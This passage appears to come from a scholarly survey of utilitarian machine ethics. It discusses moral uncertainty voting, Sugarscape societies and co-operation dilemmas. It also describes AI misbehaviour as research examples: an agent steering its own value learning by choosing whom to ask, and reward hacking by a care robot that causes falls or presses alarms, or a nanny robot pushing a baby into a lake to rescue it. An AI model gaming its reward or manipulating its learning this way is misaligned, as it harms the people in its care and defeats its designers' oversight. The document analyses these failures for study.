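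Abel and colleagues' model avoids the problem as long as the robot treats the answers as evidence about a correct utility function that is already fixed. A robot that reasons well can't expect new evidence about a fixed fact to shift its beliefs in a direction it knows in advance. The problem returns if the designer tells the robot that whatever a nurse says is right, however the robot phrases the question. If the robot can then get either answer from her by changing the wording, it is choosing its own values.

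Armstrong and three co-authors later tested this in simulation. Their agent plays a child on a 12-square grid who chooses between banking, worth 10 points, and medicine, worth 1. The agent loses 0.1 points with each step, and the first parent it asks determines which career earns points. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct.

When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent asked the mother before it collected the money. It could already predict her answer, and the detour lowered its score from 9.9 to 9.5, but without her answer it would still have given half the weight to medicine. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent took the money without asking either of them. It expected to score 4.9, but by the correct standard it scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9. A second agent avoided both mistakes by using the answer the mother would have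 given under a fixed default plan, regardless of what the agent actually did.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that an agent can almost certainly steer its own learning process if people can modify that process while it runs. Preventing this requires the designers to settle a great deal in advance, such as what counts as asking a parent. This is awkward because designers turned to learning to correct what they had failed to settle in advance.

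### Does reinforcement learning make an agent utilitarian?

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that it does, and that the result is a crude hedonistic act utilitarian. The agent learns what is good from reward, as Bentham's utilitarian does from pleasure. It decides what to do at each moment by trying to get as much reward as possible.

The argument leaves out whose good the agent is maximising. Suppose the care robot gets 1 point for every alarm it answers. When the chance of a real fall is 1%, going to Ben lowers total welfare by 3.5 units on average, but the robot goes anyway to earn its point. If the designers replace the points with the change in everyone's welfare, the robot will learn to stay with Ann. If they instead subtract a point for each lie and reward nothing else, the robot will learn to obey a duty not to lie. All three robots use the same learning algorithm,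 but only the second is utilitarian.

If the reward were the robot's pleasure, a robot that sought only its own reward would be an egoist. Roff says that utilitarianism isn't egoism, but one of her examples of act-utilitarian reasoning is someone who jumps a queue because it will increase their own pleasure. A utilitarian would also have to count the effects on the people they push past.

Calling the agent a hedonist is also questionable. Abel and colleagues distinguish an agent that tries to receive reward signals from one that knows its reward function and tries to bring about what the function scores highly. The first resembles someone pursuing pleasant feelings, while the second is more like someone pursuing a goal, which could be anything.

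Roff is more convincing when she says that choosing a reward is a moral choice, even if engineers describe it as a technical one. She also shows that both kinds of maximiser run into similar trouble, because they exploit whatever their measure of the good leaves out. She suggests giving agents several objectives, or a point at which they have enough reward. Either might help with a robot that chases alarms, whether or not it is a utilitarian.

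### A reward labelled "ethical"

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that maximising a reward is not yet the same as acting morally, even if the robot's designers meant that reward to measure morality. They draw on metanormative theory, which studies what "right", "good" and "reason" mean across domains such as morality, law and self-interest.

They credit Abel and colleagues with including a "true ethical utility function", since it at least gives moral words something to apply to. But they note that the function can contain anything. In one of the two states in cake or death, killing three people is right by definition. They also say the robot's policy is only incidentally moral. The robot asks first because doing so maximises its expected reward, and it would behave identically if the designers had labelled the same numbers "profit". Similarly,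 two people might give money to Doctors Without Borders, one because people are dying and the other to look good. Both donations help equally, but only the first person responds fittingly to the situation.

A utilitarian can answer that the patients don't care why the money came. Another complaint, that asking first is only one of the morally optimal policies, also seems weak. If baking is right, baking at once is just as good as asking first, but a robot that baked without asking would be right by luck.

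Their strongest point is that a single number can represent only one kind of reason. If you break a dinner promise to save a drowning child, you do the right thing but still owe your friend an apology, because the promise remains a reason even when something else outweighs it. On the stairs, the robot compares 16 with 11, and neither number includes its promise to Ann. A robot that kept separate scores for promises and welfare could still leave her, but it could tell her what it had weighed and apologise.

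Knoks and Slavkovik therefore prefer a system by Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that has a separate reward for each value. They object to its fixed ranking, though, since a promise can outweigh someone's need in one case but not in another. They are more critical of a Pac-Man program that learned from demonstrations to stop eating ghosts. Its learned rewards mix the ordinary goals of the game with the intended moral penalty, so there is no clear standard for calling its behaviour moral.

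### Splitting credence between theories

Cake or death assumes that somebody knows the right answer. People who agree about every fact on the stairs can still disagree about whether the robot should leave Ann. This is moral uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which ethical theory or utility function is correct, and Eckersley recommended building it into machines. A simple way to do so is to give each theory a credence, the probability that it is correct, and weight its scores accordingly. An action's expected choiceworthiness is

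Σᵢ Cᵢ × Wᵢ(a)

where Cᵢ is the credence in theory i and Wᵢ(a) is how highly that theory scores action a.

Suppose the robot gives a credence of 0.6 to utilitarianism and 0.4 to a theory whose only rule is not to leave Ann on the stairs. Under utilitarianism, the three actions score 16, 11 and 0. If the second theory scores leaving Ann at −1 and everything else at 0, leaving her has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.6 × 16 − 0.4 × 1 = 9.2, and taking her down first has 6.6. If leaving her scores −10 under the second theory, its expected choiceworthiness drops to 5.6 and the robot takes her down first. But −1 and −10 represent the same view, because the theory doesn't specify how many units of welfare a broken rule is worth. Comparing units between theories raises the same problem as comparing Ann's units with Ben's.

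Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, propose that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on its units. In their variance voting, the robot chooses the action with the highest value of

Σᵢ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the total score that theory i expects if the robot takes action a in state s and then carries on with its actual policy. μᵢ(s) is the average of those scores over the available actions, and σᵢ measures how widely they spread, averaged over all the states the robot meets. If the stairs are the only decision it ever faces, the two methods disagree:

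| Action | Utilitarian score | Rule-based score | Expected choiceworthiness | Variance vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Ann and go to Ben | 16 | −1 | **9.2** | 0.06 |
| Take Ann down first | 11 | 0 | 6.6 | **0.46** |
| Ignore the alarm | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.53 |

Multiplying the rule-based scores by ten or by a million doesn't change the votes. The robot leaves Ann only if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 0.74.

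Ecoffet and Lehman compared this method with Nash voting, which gives each theory the same budget of votes for an episode. A learning algorithm for each theory works out how to use them, and the robot weights the votes by its credence in each theory. The tests used small grid worlds with runaway trolleys. In one, the robot could push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing and let it hit between one and ten people. Diverting the trolley was the natural compromise, because it scored just below pushing the man under utilitarianism and just below doing nothing under the deontological theory.

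Nash voting almost never chose the compromise, because the theory with the higher credence put all its votes on its preferred option and won. In a simpler trolley problem with two options, the number of people on the track made no difference unless the episode contained a second dilemma worth saving votes for. Variance voting chose the compromise when the credences were close, and responded to the number of people in danger. These results are mainly illustrative because Ecoffet and Lehman trained each version only once.

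Variance voting has its own defect, because an option that no theory would choose can change the result. With the credence in utilitarianism raised to 0.8, the vote favours leaving Ann by 0.56 to 0.38. If the robot also has a fourth option, throwing her down the stairs, which utilitarianism scores at −100 and the other theory at −2, the vote switches to taking her down, by 0.67 to 0.52. The −100 widens the spread of utilitarian scores so much that the gap between 16 and 11 hardly affects the vote. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same defect when they added a "doomsday" button to the trolley problem. Arrow's theorem implies that any voting rule without some defect of this kind must either let a single theory dictate the result or sometimes choose an option that every theory ranks below another.

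Giving each theory equal influence is also a moral assumption. If a theory implies that hardly anything in a care home matters morally, rescaling makes its weak preferences count as much as other theories' strong ones. Someone must also set the credences, and Ecoffet and Lehman suggest basing them on the designer's own beliefs or a survey. Even so, a credence of 0.6 seems easier to defend than a figure for how many hours of pain are as bad as one broken promise.

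### Planning under several theories

Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, avoid both exchange rates and credences. The people responsible for the machine rank the theories, with ties allowed, and each theory keeps its own kind of score. One might count deaths while another records only whether anyone broke the law. The planner never adds these scores together. It uses a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson called hypothetical retrospection, which judges a decision by imagining how it would look from each of the ways it could turn out:

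1. The planner finds every policy that no other policy beats. One policy beats another if it is better by at least one standard and no worse by the rest.
2. For each of these policies, it works out the possible outcomes and their probabilities.
3. It raises an objection to an outcome if, according to some theory, another policy could have ended better and also had better prospects from the start. It drops the objection if a higher-ranked theory prefers the policy under criticism.
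4. It weights each objection by the probability of the outcome and adds them up. The total is the policy's non-acceptability, and the planner picks the policy with the lowest.

For example, a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. It will have reason to regret making the beauty product, because it missed the chance to save lives, but not researching the drug, even if the research fails, because the gamble was good at the time. With utilitarianism as the only theory, the procedure always picks the policy with the highest expected utility, since no other policy had better prospects. It differs from ordinary expected-utility maximisation only when there are several theories.

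The team tested the planner on a dilemma from the ethics literature. Hal, who is diabetic, has lost his insulin and will get more in 200 minutes. He has a 60% chance of dying in every ten minutes he goes without it. He could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who would then have a 10% chance of dying in every ten minutes. One theory counts only Hal's welfare and another counts only Carla's.

| Theories and ranking | Chosen policy | Non-acceptability |
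|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Hal's welfare above Carla's | Steal | 0 |
| Carla's welfare above Hal's | Wait | 0 |
| Both equal, plus a ban on stealing | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and a ban on stealing without compensation, both above Carla's welfare | Steal and leave a large payment | 0.147 |

The choices look sensible, but a simpler method would have made some of them too. Adding Hal's and Carla's expected utilities gives −10.03 for stealing and −10.21 for waiting, so a plain utilitarian would also steal. Kolker and colleagues say that allowing compensation partly restores the policy's acceptability, with the figure falling from 0.237 to 0.147 (lower is better). But that test also moved Carla's welfare to a lower rank, and in the first two rows that move alone reduced the figure from 0.109 to 0. The compensation may therefore have contributed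 little to the improvement.

Each run took less than a tenth of a second, on a problem with only 286 combinations of state and time. Longer plans soon take too long to check, so the team recommends the planner for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. The robot's choice on the stairs is small enough, but someone would still have to rank the theories, and a strict ranking can hide the conflict between them. With Hal's welfare ranked first, the planner gives stealing a perfect score of 0, although Carla may die because of it.

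## When many utilitarian agents share a world

The examples so far have had only one machine in the home, the care robot. If there were ten care robots, the best action for each would depend on what the other nine did, so a way of choosing actions that works for a single robot might fail. Researchers have mostly studied this problem with simulated agents, because they can run a simulated society hundreds of times, for generations each time, and count how often it dies out.

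### Sugarscape

Many of these studies use Sugarscape, a simulation that Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published in 1996. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) calls it an archetypal agent-based model. Its world is a grid with sugar growing on some of the cells. In the original version, an agent moves at every step to the cell with the most sugar within its vision and eats some of the sugar it has stored. Fuller versions add a second resource, spice, and an agent starves if it runs out of either. Simple rules like these can produce trade, borders and segregation that nobody programmed.

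Kremer-Herman, Gupta and Severson (2024), in *Blueprints for Machine Ethics*, rebuilt the simulation and replaced the rule that agents use to choose their moves. Each world started with 250 agents in three tribes, scattered at random, some of them carrying diseases. Agents could trade, lend, have children and leave them an inheritance, and kill members of other tribes for their sugar and spice. An agent lived for at most 100 steps and the simulation ran for 5,000, or at least 50 generations. The team ran each kind of society in the same 500 starting worlds. Because the program is deterministic, any difference in outcome between societies that start in the same world comes from how their agents make decisions.

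### Bentham's calculus on a grid

To score a move, an agent estimates the happiness h that it would bring to each person it affects:

h = cp[e(i + d) + γe_f(i_f + d_f)]

- c is certainty, or how likely the result is.
- p is propinquity, which gives a result less weight if it takes longer to arrive.
- e, i and d are the extent, intensity and duration of the immediate reward. Extent was Bentham's word for how many people an act affects.
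- e_f, i_f and d_f are the same three quantities for the estimated future reward.
- γ is a discount factor, which the team set at 0.5.

Bentham's other two variables, fecundity and purity, have no symbols because the future reward is meant to cover them. Suppose a move is certain to succeed (c = 1) but takes a while (p = 0.5), and both extents are 1. If the immediate reward has an intensity of 0.6 and a duration of 0.4, and the future reward has an intensity of 0.4 and a duration of 0.2, then h = 0.5 × [1.0 + 0.5 × 0.6] = 0.65.

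The formula is a loose translation of Bentham. It adds intensity and duration, where Bentham multiplied them, so a pleasure of no intensity would still score for its length. It also seems to count the number of people affected twice, once through e and again when the agent adds up everyone's h. The team describes its versions of ethical theories as layperson-level and invites corrections.

The agent then combines the scores using a selfishness weight s between 0 and 1. It multiplies its own happiness by s and everyone else's by 1 − s. An altruist has s = 0 and ignores its own happiness, an egoist has s = 1 and ignores everyone else's, and a utilitarian has s = 0.5 and weights everyone's happiness equally, including its own. Gips's 1991 formula also covered these cases.

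Suppose an agent could move to a cell that is worth 6 to it, but two hungry neighbours need that cell and would lose 4 and 3 if the agent took it. If the agent gives its own welfare weight s and its neighbours' welfare weight 1 − s, the move scores 6s − 7(1 − s), or 13s − 7, and staying put scores 0. The agent takes the cell only if s is above about 0.54, so a utilitarian, who weighs everyone equally (s = 0.5), leaves it for the neighbours.

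### Which societies survived

Every society began with a period of violence and hunger, which the team calls the "murderous period". Utilitarian societies nearly always recovered. More than half of the egoist and altruist societies died out, and so did more than half of those that kept Sugarscape's original greedy rule. Egoists killed each other for resources, and altruists starved or walked into danger whenever doing so helped a neighbour even slightly.

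The paper puts the utilitarians' survival advantage at more than twofold in one place and more than threefold in another. *The Need for Greed in Artificial Decisionmakers*, by Kremer-Herman and Gupta, reports a smaller study with 100 worlds. In it, 67% of altruist societies and 62% of egoist societies died out, but no utilitarian ones did. The utilitarians were thus about 3.0 times as likely to survive as the altruists and 2.6 times as likely as the egoists.

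In the 500 worlds, the average utilitarian population settled at more than three times that of the others. This average counted extinct societies as zero, but utilitarian populations were still clearly larger among surviving societies alone. Utilitarian agents also lived longer, and their societies had more total wealth. Each agent had less wealth on average but could survive longer on it. This is possible because the measure of survival time takes account of an agent's maximum age, so wealth beyond what an agent could eat in its lifetime adds nothing.

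Utilitarian societies also had a slightly higher death rate, which the team attributes to agents dying for the good of the group. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In a stable population, the share of agents who die at each step is roughly one divided by the average lifespan, so longer lives should mean a lower rate. Extinct societies have nobody left to die, so if they were counted as zero here too, they would have lowered the average death rates for the other types of society.

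To check that 5,000 steps were enough, the team ran the same worlds for 50,000. The results hardly changed.

### How much selfishness a society can stand

Kremer-Herman and Gupta also tried every value of s from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, giving all agents in a society the same value.

| Selfishness weight s | Societies that died out |
|---|---|
| 0 (altruist) | 67% |
| 0.01–0.05 | 1.0% |
| 0.06–0.49 | 1.0–1.8% |
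| 0.50 (utilitarian) | 0% |
| 0.51–0.80 | 1.0–1.8% |
| 0.81–0.85 | 5.2% |
| 0.86–0.90 | 21.0% |
| 0.91–0.95 | 56.0% |
| 0.96–0.99 | 66.7% |
| 1 (egoist) | 62% |

The most surprising result is that the nearly altruistic societies did about as well as the utilitarian ones, even though an agent with s = 0.05 gives each neighbour 19 times as much weight as itself. The altruists' sacrifices were so wasteful that even a tiny weight on itself stops an agent from making them. Suppose an agent would lose 20 units by dying and its neighbours would gain 0.1. With s = 0, dying scores 0.1, so the agent dies. With s = 0.01, dying scores 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 20, or about −0.1, so it lives.

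At the other end, an agent with s = 0.8 counts itself four times as heavily as anyone else, and its society still almost always survived. The perfect result at s = 0.5 could be luck. If the true extinction rate there were 1.2%, as it was for many other values, a set of 100 worlds would have no extinctions about 30% of the time. Later studies also found no extinctions in 200 worlds with equal weights, so equal weights may have a small advantage. But the evidence for equal weights is much weaker than the comparison with egoists and altruists suggests. The societies needed agents to give some weight to themselves and some to others, and a wide range of weights worked.

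### Mixed societies and changing weights

Real machines will have different makers and different goals, so Kremer-Herman and colleagues mixed utilitarians with egoists in the same 500 worlds, in every proportion from none to all. With at least 40% utilitarians at the start, more than half of the societies had grown in population by the end. With 60%, about three quarters had, and results varied much less from one world to another. The published results are for whole societies, so they don't show whether the egoists in a mixed society did better than the utilitarians around them, which would matter to a company deciding which kind of robot to sell.

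*Dynamic Greed in Artificial Moral Agents* (Kremer-Herman and Jiang, 2025) lets the weight s change during an agent's life. After each turn, an agent calculates how long it could survive on its current stock. If that time has fallen since the last turn, it raises s by 0.01. Otherwise, it lowers s by 0.01. The table shows how many societies died out in 200 worlds.

| Starting weight | Extinct with fixed weights | Extinct with adaptive weights |
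|---|---|---|
| 0 (altruist) | 83 | 61 |
| 0.5 (utilitarian) | 0 | 13 |
| 1 (egoist) | 89 | 26 |

Adapting helped the egoists most. Those who survived the early fighting had plenty to eat, so their weights fell, and their societies settled at an average of about 0.52, compared with about 0.25 for the altruists. Adapting made things worse for the utilitarians, because their weights dropped sharply in the early period.

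Sixty-one of the adaptive altruist societies died out, which is odd because a fixed weight of 0.01 had been enough to save nearly all societies in the earlier study. The likely reason is that an adaptive altruist's weight rises to 0.01 only after a bad turn, and one good turn takes it back to exactly 0, the threshold for disaster.

The extinction rates also depend a lot on the set-up. Egoist societies died out in 62% of worlds in the 2024 study and 44.5% in the 2025 study, which used a newer release of the lab's program. The fixed-weight utilitarian societies did not die out in either study.

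### Conflict and a basic income

If nobody can make every company's machines utilitarian, one alternative is to change the machines' environment. In *A Case for Embedding Moral Reasoning in Artificial Agents Engaged in Conflict*, Kremer-Herman and Milkowski gave every agent in some greedy societies a universal basic income of one unit of sugar and one of spice per step. They then made fighting more common by adding a tribe, which gave each agent more potential victims, and by raising the limit on loot, which made each killing more profitable. The table shows extinctions in 200 worlds.

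| Tribes | Loot limit | Greedy | Greedy with basic income | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 71 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 103 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 157 | 117 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 177 | 151 | 0 |

When there was little conflict, the income worked almost as well as utilitarian agents did. But one more unit of loot raised extinctions from 4 to 117. Paying agents enough to live on doesn't remove the reward for robbing them, and it may give robbers more to take.

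The income did best on one measure, average population. With four tribes and a loot limit of 2, the societies that received it had the largest average, even with extinct societies counted as zero. The utilitarians were happier, lived slightly longer, and early on lost about half as large a share of their population to combat as the greedy societies did, but they still killed when the calculation favoured it.

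This comparison is slightly unfair to both sides. The utilitarian societies never received the income, which is free food that no one is taxed to provide. The greedy societies had no police to punish attacks. In this version of Sugarscape, a richer agent always beats a poorer one, and the attacker knows this in advance. Any of the victim's wealth above the loot limit is destroyed. Selfish people and companies usually live under laws that make robbery not worth the risk, and adding such laws to the simulation might save many of the greedy societies without changing anyone's values.

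### From the grid to real machines

Kremer-Herman and colleagues hope their work will give industry ready-made ethical theories, but it is unclear how much we can learn about a care home from survival in Sugarscape.

In the simulation, welfare consists of little more than sugar and spice. The team admits that this captures only a fraction of what Bentham meant by utility, and suggests adding a third resource, called "nice", that agents would earn for ethical behaviour. Nothing on the grid represents Ann's dignity or Ben's fear, so the simulation leaves out the hardest part of building a utilitarian robot, which is measuring how well off people are.

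The measures of success are also close to what the utilitarian agents maximise. These agents choose moves that increase the resources of everyone nearby, and the team judges societies by population, total wealth and how long agents could live on their stocks. The team argues that these measures, which all concern resources, favour greedy agents. But a greedy agent tries to increase only its own share, so it is unsurprising that agents told to increase the group's total end up with a larger one.

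The 2025 studies include a better test, a happiness score that agents don't try to raise. It covers health, family, friends, relative wealth and remorse for killing. Utilitarian societies averaged just above 2 out of 4, the highest of the six kinds of society in Kremer-Herman and Jiang's study. But the designers chose to make killing cause remorse, which was bound to favor societies with fewer killings.

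An earlier project shows how far such decisions can determine the result. *Computer Simulations of Ethics* (Lasquety-Reyes, 2023) describes simulations by Steven Mascaro and colleagues in which the researchers, not the agents, applied act utilitarianism. They ran a world with and without a given act, and called the act ethical if it raised the population's total health. By this test, suicide could be ethical in a severe food shortage, but rape never was. The programmers had set the rape victim's loss at 70 units and the attacker's gain at 5. Lasquety-Reyes asks why the loss was 70 and not 100 or 150. The verdict on rape is not in doubt, but the simulation can't justify it, because the programmers chose the numbers that produced it.

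Sugarscape agents can also easily work out what others need, because they can calculate a move's effect on a neighbour from the neighbour's actual stock and appetite. Ann's robot has to guess what she needs or ask her, and she may exaggerate. No agent in these studies lies about being hungry to get a better cell, but other researchers have started to allow dishonesty. In *You Only Align Once* (2026), for example, 100 agents run by language models depend on trading sugar for spice, and each can promise a trade and then break the promise. The utilitarian calculus might do much worse there, because an agent that gives way to whoever reports the greatest need is easy to exploit.

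Some agents are sacrificed because the unhappiness of an agent doomed by a neighbour's move counts in the total, but the happiness of the others can outweigh it. Kremer-Herman and colleagues call this scenario unsettling and acknowledge that it is a key criticism of utilitarianism. If thirty agents each gain 1 unit from a death in which the victim loses 20, total utility rises, so the death is justified under the theory and counts as a success in the survival figures. Rawls's objection that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons applies here unchanged.

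*From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (2025) places Sugarscape among thought experiments, which offer metaphors and rough trends instead of precise answers. That seems the right way to read the 40% figure and the limit of 0.8, since both would probably change with the amount of food or the rules of combat. The failure of pure altruism is more likely to apply elsewhere, because its cause isn't specific to Sugarscape. If every robot in the home gives no weight to its own battery, they may all run out of power while helping each other with minor tasks.

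### When two robots must choose together

Sugarscape agents take turns, so each can see where the previous one went before moving. Robots that act at the same time have a harder problem, which the philosopher Donald Regan analysed in his 1980 book *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*.

Suppose two robots can either lift Ben off the floor (A) or carry a heavy pot of soup to the dining room (B). Each job takes both robots, and they can't communicate. The table gives total welfare.

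| | Second robot chooses A | Second robot chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| First robot chooses A | 10 | 0 |
| First robot chooses B | 0 | 6 |

If both carry the soup, each has acted rightly by act utilitarian standards, because switching to Ben alone would lower the total from 6 to 0. But Ben is still on the floor, and helping him together would have produced 10. So even if every agent in a group does what act utilitarianism requires, the group may not produce the most welfare.

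Expected utility helps a little. If a robot thinks the other will choose A with probability q, then A is worth 10q and B is worth 6(1 − q), so it should choose A whenever q is above 0.375. If neither robot has any idea what the other will choose, both will go to Ben. They end up with 6 only if each has good reason to expect B, for instance because they have carried the soup together every day for a month.

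A rule utilitarian would follow the rule "lift people first", because the total would be 10 if everyone followed it. The rule fails when the other robot comes from a different manufacturer and always carries the soup. The rule-follower then cannot lift Ben, and the total is 0. An act utilitarian who knew the other robot's habits would at least have got the soup delivered.

Regan proposed a third view, co-operative utilitarianism. Each agent should first identify who else is willing to co-operate, and then play its part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave. This produces 10 with a willing partner and 6 with a stubborn one. Finding out who is willing is difficult, especially since each agent also needs to know that the others have found out.

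Machines have an advantage here because they can exchange messages in milliseconds. Two robots that know they run the same program on the same information don't need to exchange any, since they can't choose differently and only have to compare 10 with 6. But being identical is a problem when the robots should do different jobs. If Ben's and Cara's alarms go off together, both robots may run to Ben. Designers can prevent this with a simple rule, such as using serial numbers to decide which robot goes where.

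### A simulated vote

Harsanyi thought problems like this one gave rule utilitarianism a clear advantage. In a 1982 article, he imagined 1,000 people who support an important measure and 800 who oppose it. Voting is slightly inconvenient. An act utilitarian supporter will vote only if exactly 800 other supporters will, because otherwise one more vote wouldn't change the result. That is very unlikely, so most of them stay home and the measure fails. Rule utilitarians can choose only between everyone voting and nobody voting, so they all vote and the measure passes.

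In the 2007 thesis *SophoLab*, Wiegel tried to program this argument and found it incomplete. To decide whether to vote, an act utilitarian has to know what the others intend, but their intentions depend on what everyone else intends, including the first voter. Harsanyi never explained how anyone would form beliefs about the others' intentions. Wiegel filled the gap by giving each agent an initial inclination to vote or not. Before the vote, agents met in random groups and could ask each other about their intentions, with a small penalty for asking.

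An agent received 50 points for staying away if its side won and 40 for voting if its side won. If its side lost, it received 10 for staying away and nothing for voting. Wiegel compared three decision rules for act utilitarians:

1. Vote only if your own vote is likely to be decisive. This is Harsanyi's version.
2. Do the same, but with a wider margin, because the estimate of turnout may be wrong.
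3. If turnout looks close to what is needed, stick with your intention. If it looks too low, vote, and if it looks more than high enough, stay away.

Act utilitarians using the first rule never won, even when they had a majority, as Harsanyi predicted. Those using the second sometimes won. Those using the third almost always won when they had a majority by a margin of at least about 3.5 votes.

In one test, 48 act utilitarians used the third rule against 32 opponents in six votes and averaged 243 points. Rule utilitarians in their place would have voted every time and received 240 each. The small difference came from agents who stayed away while others won the vote for them. The luckiest act utilitarian finished with 288 points and the unluckiest with 228.

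The results also depended on the burden of gathering information. Act utilitarians could do slightly better than rule utilitarians when this burden was small, but did worse when it was large. Wiegel concludes that the two theories lie on a single scale and differ in what they assume about this burden. With a wide enough margin, the second rule becomes the rule utilitarian policy that everyone always votes. Wiegel also points out the paradox that shared rules, by making other people's behaviour easier to predict, create the conditions in which act utilitarians do well.

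These results don't settle the dispute, as Wiegel acknowledges. The rule utilitarians had only one crude rule, and a better one, such as drawing lots to let a few supporters stay home, might have scored higher. The third rule is also hard to justify for an individual act utilitarian, since an agent following it votes when its side seems to be losing, even if one vote won't help.

But Harsanyi's version is a poor account of act utilitarianism. A utilitarian should multiply the chance that their vote is decisive by the benefit to everyone. In the test with 80 agents, winning was worth 40 points to each of the 48 supporters. If each of the 32 opponents lost 40 points, the net gain was 640 points. Staying at home gained 10. An agent should therefore vote if its chance of being decisive is above about 1.6%, and a smaller chance would be enough for a more important measure. None of the three rules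 includes this calculation.

### Learning beside selfish partners

Wiegel's agents followed fixed rules. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) gave agents different moral rewards and let them learn by playing three games repeatedly in pairs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both co-operate than if both defect. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, someone has to make a sacrifice or everyone suffers. In the Stag Hunt, co-operating is best if the partner does too, but it is risky because the partner may not.

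A selfish learner's reward is its own score in the game, and a utilitarian learner's is the sum of both players' scores. Other learners follow a norm against defecting on a partner who has just co-operated, or have a virtue such as fairness. Suppose the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma each get 3 if both co-operate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the co-operator gets 1. The table gives each kind of learner's reward when its partner always defects. Fairness here is 1 minus the ratio of the gap between the two scores to their sum.

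| Learner | Reward for co-operating | Reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Follows the norm | 0 | 0 |
| Fair | 1 − 3/5 = 0.4 | 1 |

The utilitarian learns to co-operate with a partner who exploits it. The fair learner protects itself by defecting, and the norm follower has no guidance, because its partner never co-operates. Two utilitarians learn to co-operate with each other and get the best joint result. The danger comes from partners who care only about themselves. Kremer-Herman and Jiang give the example of Waymo's self-driving cars, which have sometimes been so polite that human drivers took advantage of them.

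A utilitarian can consistently deny that being exploited is a failure, because the total is 5 when it co-operates and 4 when it retaliates, and who gets the points doesn't matter. But this leaves out what the partner learns. A selfish partner that gets 4 points for defecting has no reason to stop, so the total stays at 5 when it could be 6.

A more far-sighted utilitarian might use tit for tat, the strategy that won Robert Axelrod's tournament for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It co-operates first and then copies the partner's last move. Over ten rounds, it produces a total welfare of 60 if the partner responds by co-operating throughout, and 41 if the partner never co-operates. Co-operating unconditionally with a partner that always defects produces 50. The utilitarian should therefore use tit for tat if the partner is more than about 47% likely to respond by co-operating. Retaliation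 lowers welfare in the round where it happens, so a utilitarian that looks only one step ahead will never use tit for tat.

Agents can also protect themselves by choosing whom to deal with. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, the same team let a mixed population of learners choose their partners for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and found that some kinds of moral agent could steer selfish ones towards co-operation. A care robot has less freedom to choose. It can refuse to share a charging point with a delivery robot that never gives way, but it must still look after Ben if he presses his alarm too often.

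## When the utility function is wrong

The number of alarms the care robot answers is normally a fair guide to how useful it has been. But if the robot gets a point for each alarm and tries to maximize its score, it can move Ben's walking frame out of reach, wait for him to fall, and get a point for helping him up. It could score even more by pressing the alarm buttons itself. A small mistake by the designers about what to count can lead the robot to harm the people it should help.

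*Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* (Yun, Oren and Croitoru, 2022) describes a robot nanny with the same fault. A baby in a lake scores −0.2 and a rescued baby scores 0.5, so the robot gains 0.3 each time it pushes the baby in and pulls it out. Averaging the scores instead of adding them doesn't remove the problem, because one rescue averages 0.15 and so do two rescues with a push in between. The paper proposes two other measures. Both score a single rescue at 0, and they score two rescues with a push in between at −0.1 and −0.05 respectively. But a robot that finds a baby in the lake and does nothing also scores 0 on both measures, so it has no reason to attempt a rescue.

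Neither robot is utilitarian, because its points don't measure welfare. But every working machine needs a proxy for welfare, so the designer has to know how much damage an error in the proxy can do.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose the robot's score for an option is the option's true welfare plus an error. The error is independent of the welfare, and both follow normal distributions (bell curves) with a mean of 0. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for the expected welfare W of an option that scores x:

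E[W | score = x] = x × Var(W) / (Var(W) + Var(error))

If welfare and error have equal variances, an option that scores x has an expected welfare of x/2. An option that scores 20 has an expected welfare of 10, because on average half of a high score is error. If welfare has a standard deviation of 1 and the robot picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 options, its choice will have an average score of about 4.6 and an average welfare of about 2.3. The option with the most welfare would average 3.2. The robot overestimates the welfare of its choice, but picking the highest-scoring option is still its best policy.

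Things are much worse if large errors are more common. Suppose the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x² for every x above 1. Options that score above 10 then have an expected welfare of only about 0.2, and options that score above 100 have about 0.02. The chance of a welfare of 10 is one in 10²³, while the chance of an error of 10 or more is one in a hundred, so nearly all such scores are due to error.

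*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If the errors are independent of welfare and heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, then under some technical conditions the expected welfare of options that score above a threshold falls back to the average for all options as the threshold rises. If the errors have very light tails and welfare has no upper limit, expected welfare rises without limit instead.

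A high correlation between score and welfare doesn't show which case applies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, estimate how selective a decision-maker can be before a higher score no longer indicates higher welfare. By their rule of thumb, with a correlation of 0.99 and normal errors, a decision-maker can pick the best of roughly 50 billion options. With heavier-tailed errors, they warn against being more selective than the top 14%, and picking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the largest errors occur where welfare is lowest, pursuing a higher score can lower welfare without limit. This applies to the alarm robot, because some of the easiest ways to raise its score involve hurting Ben.

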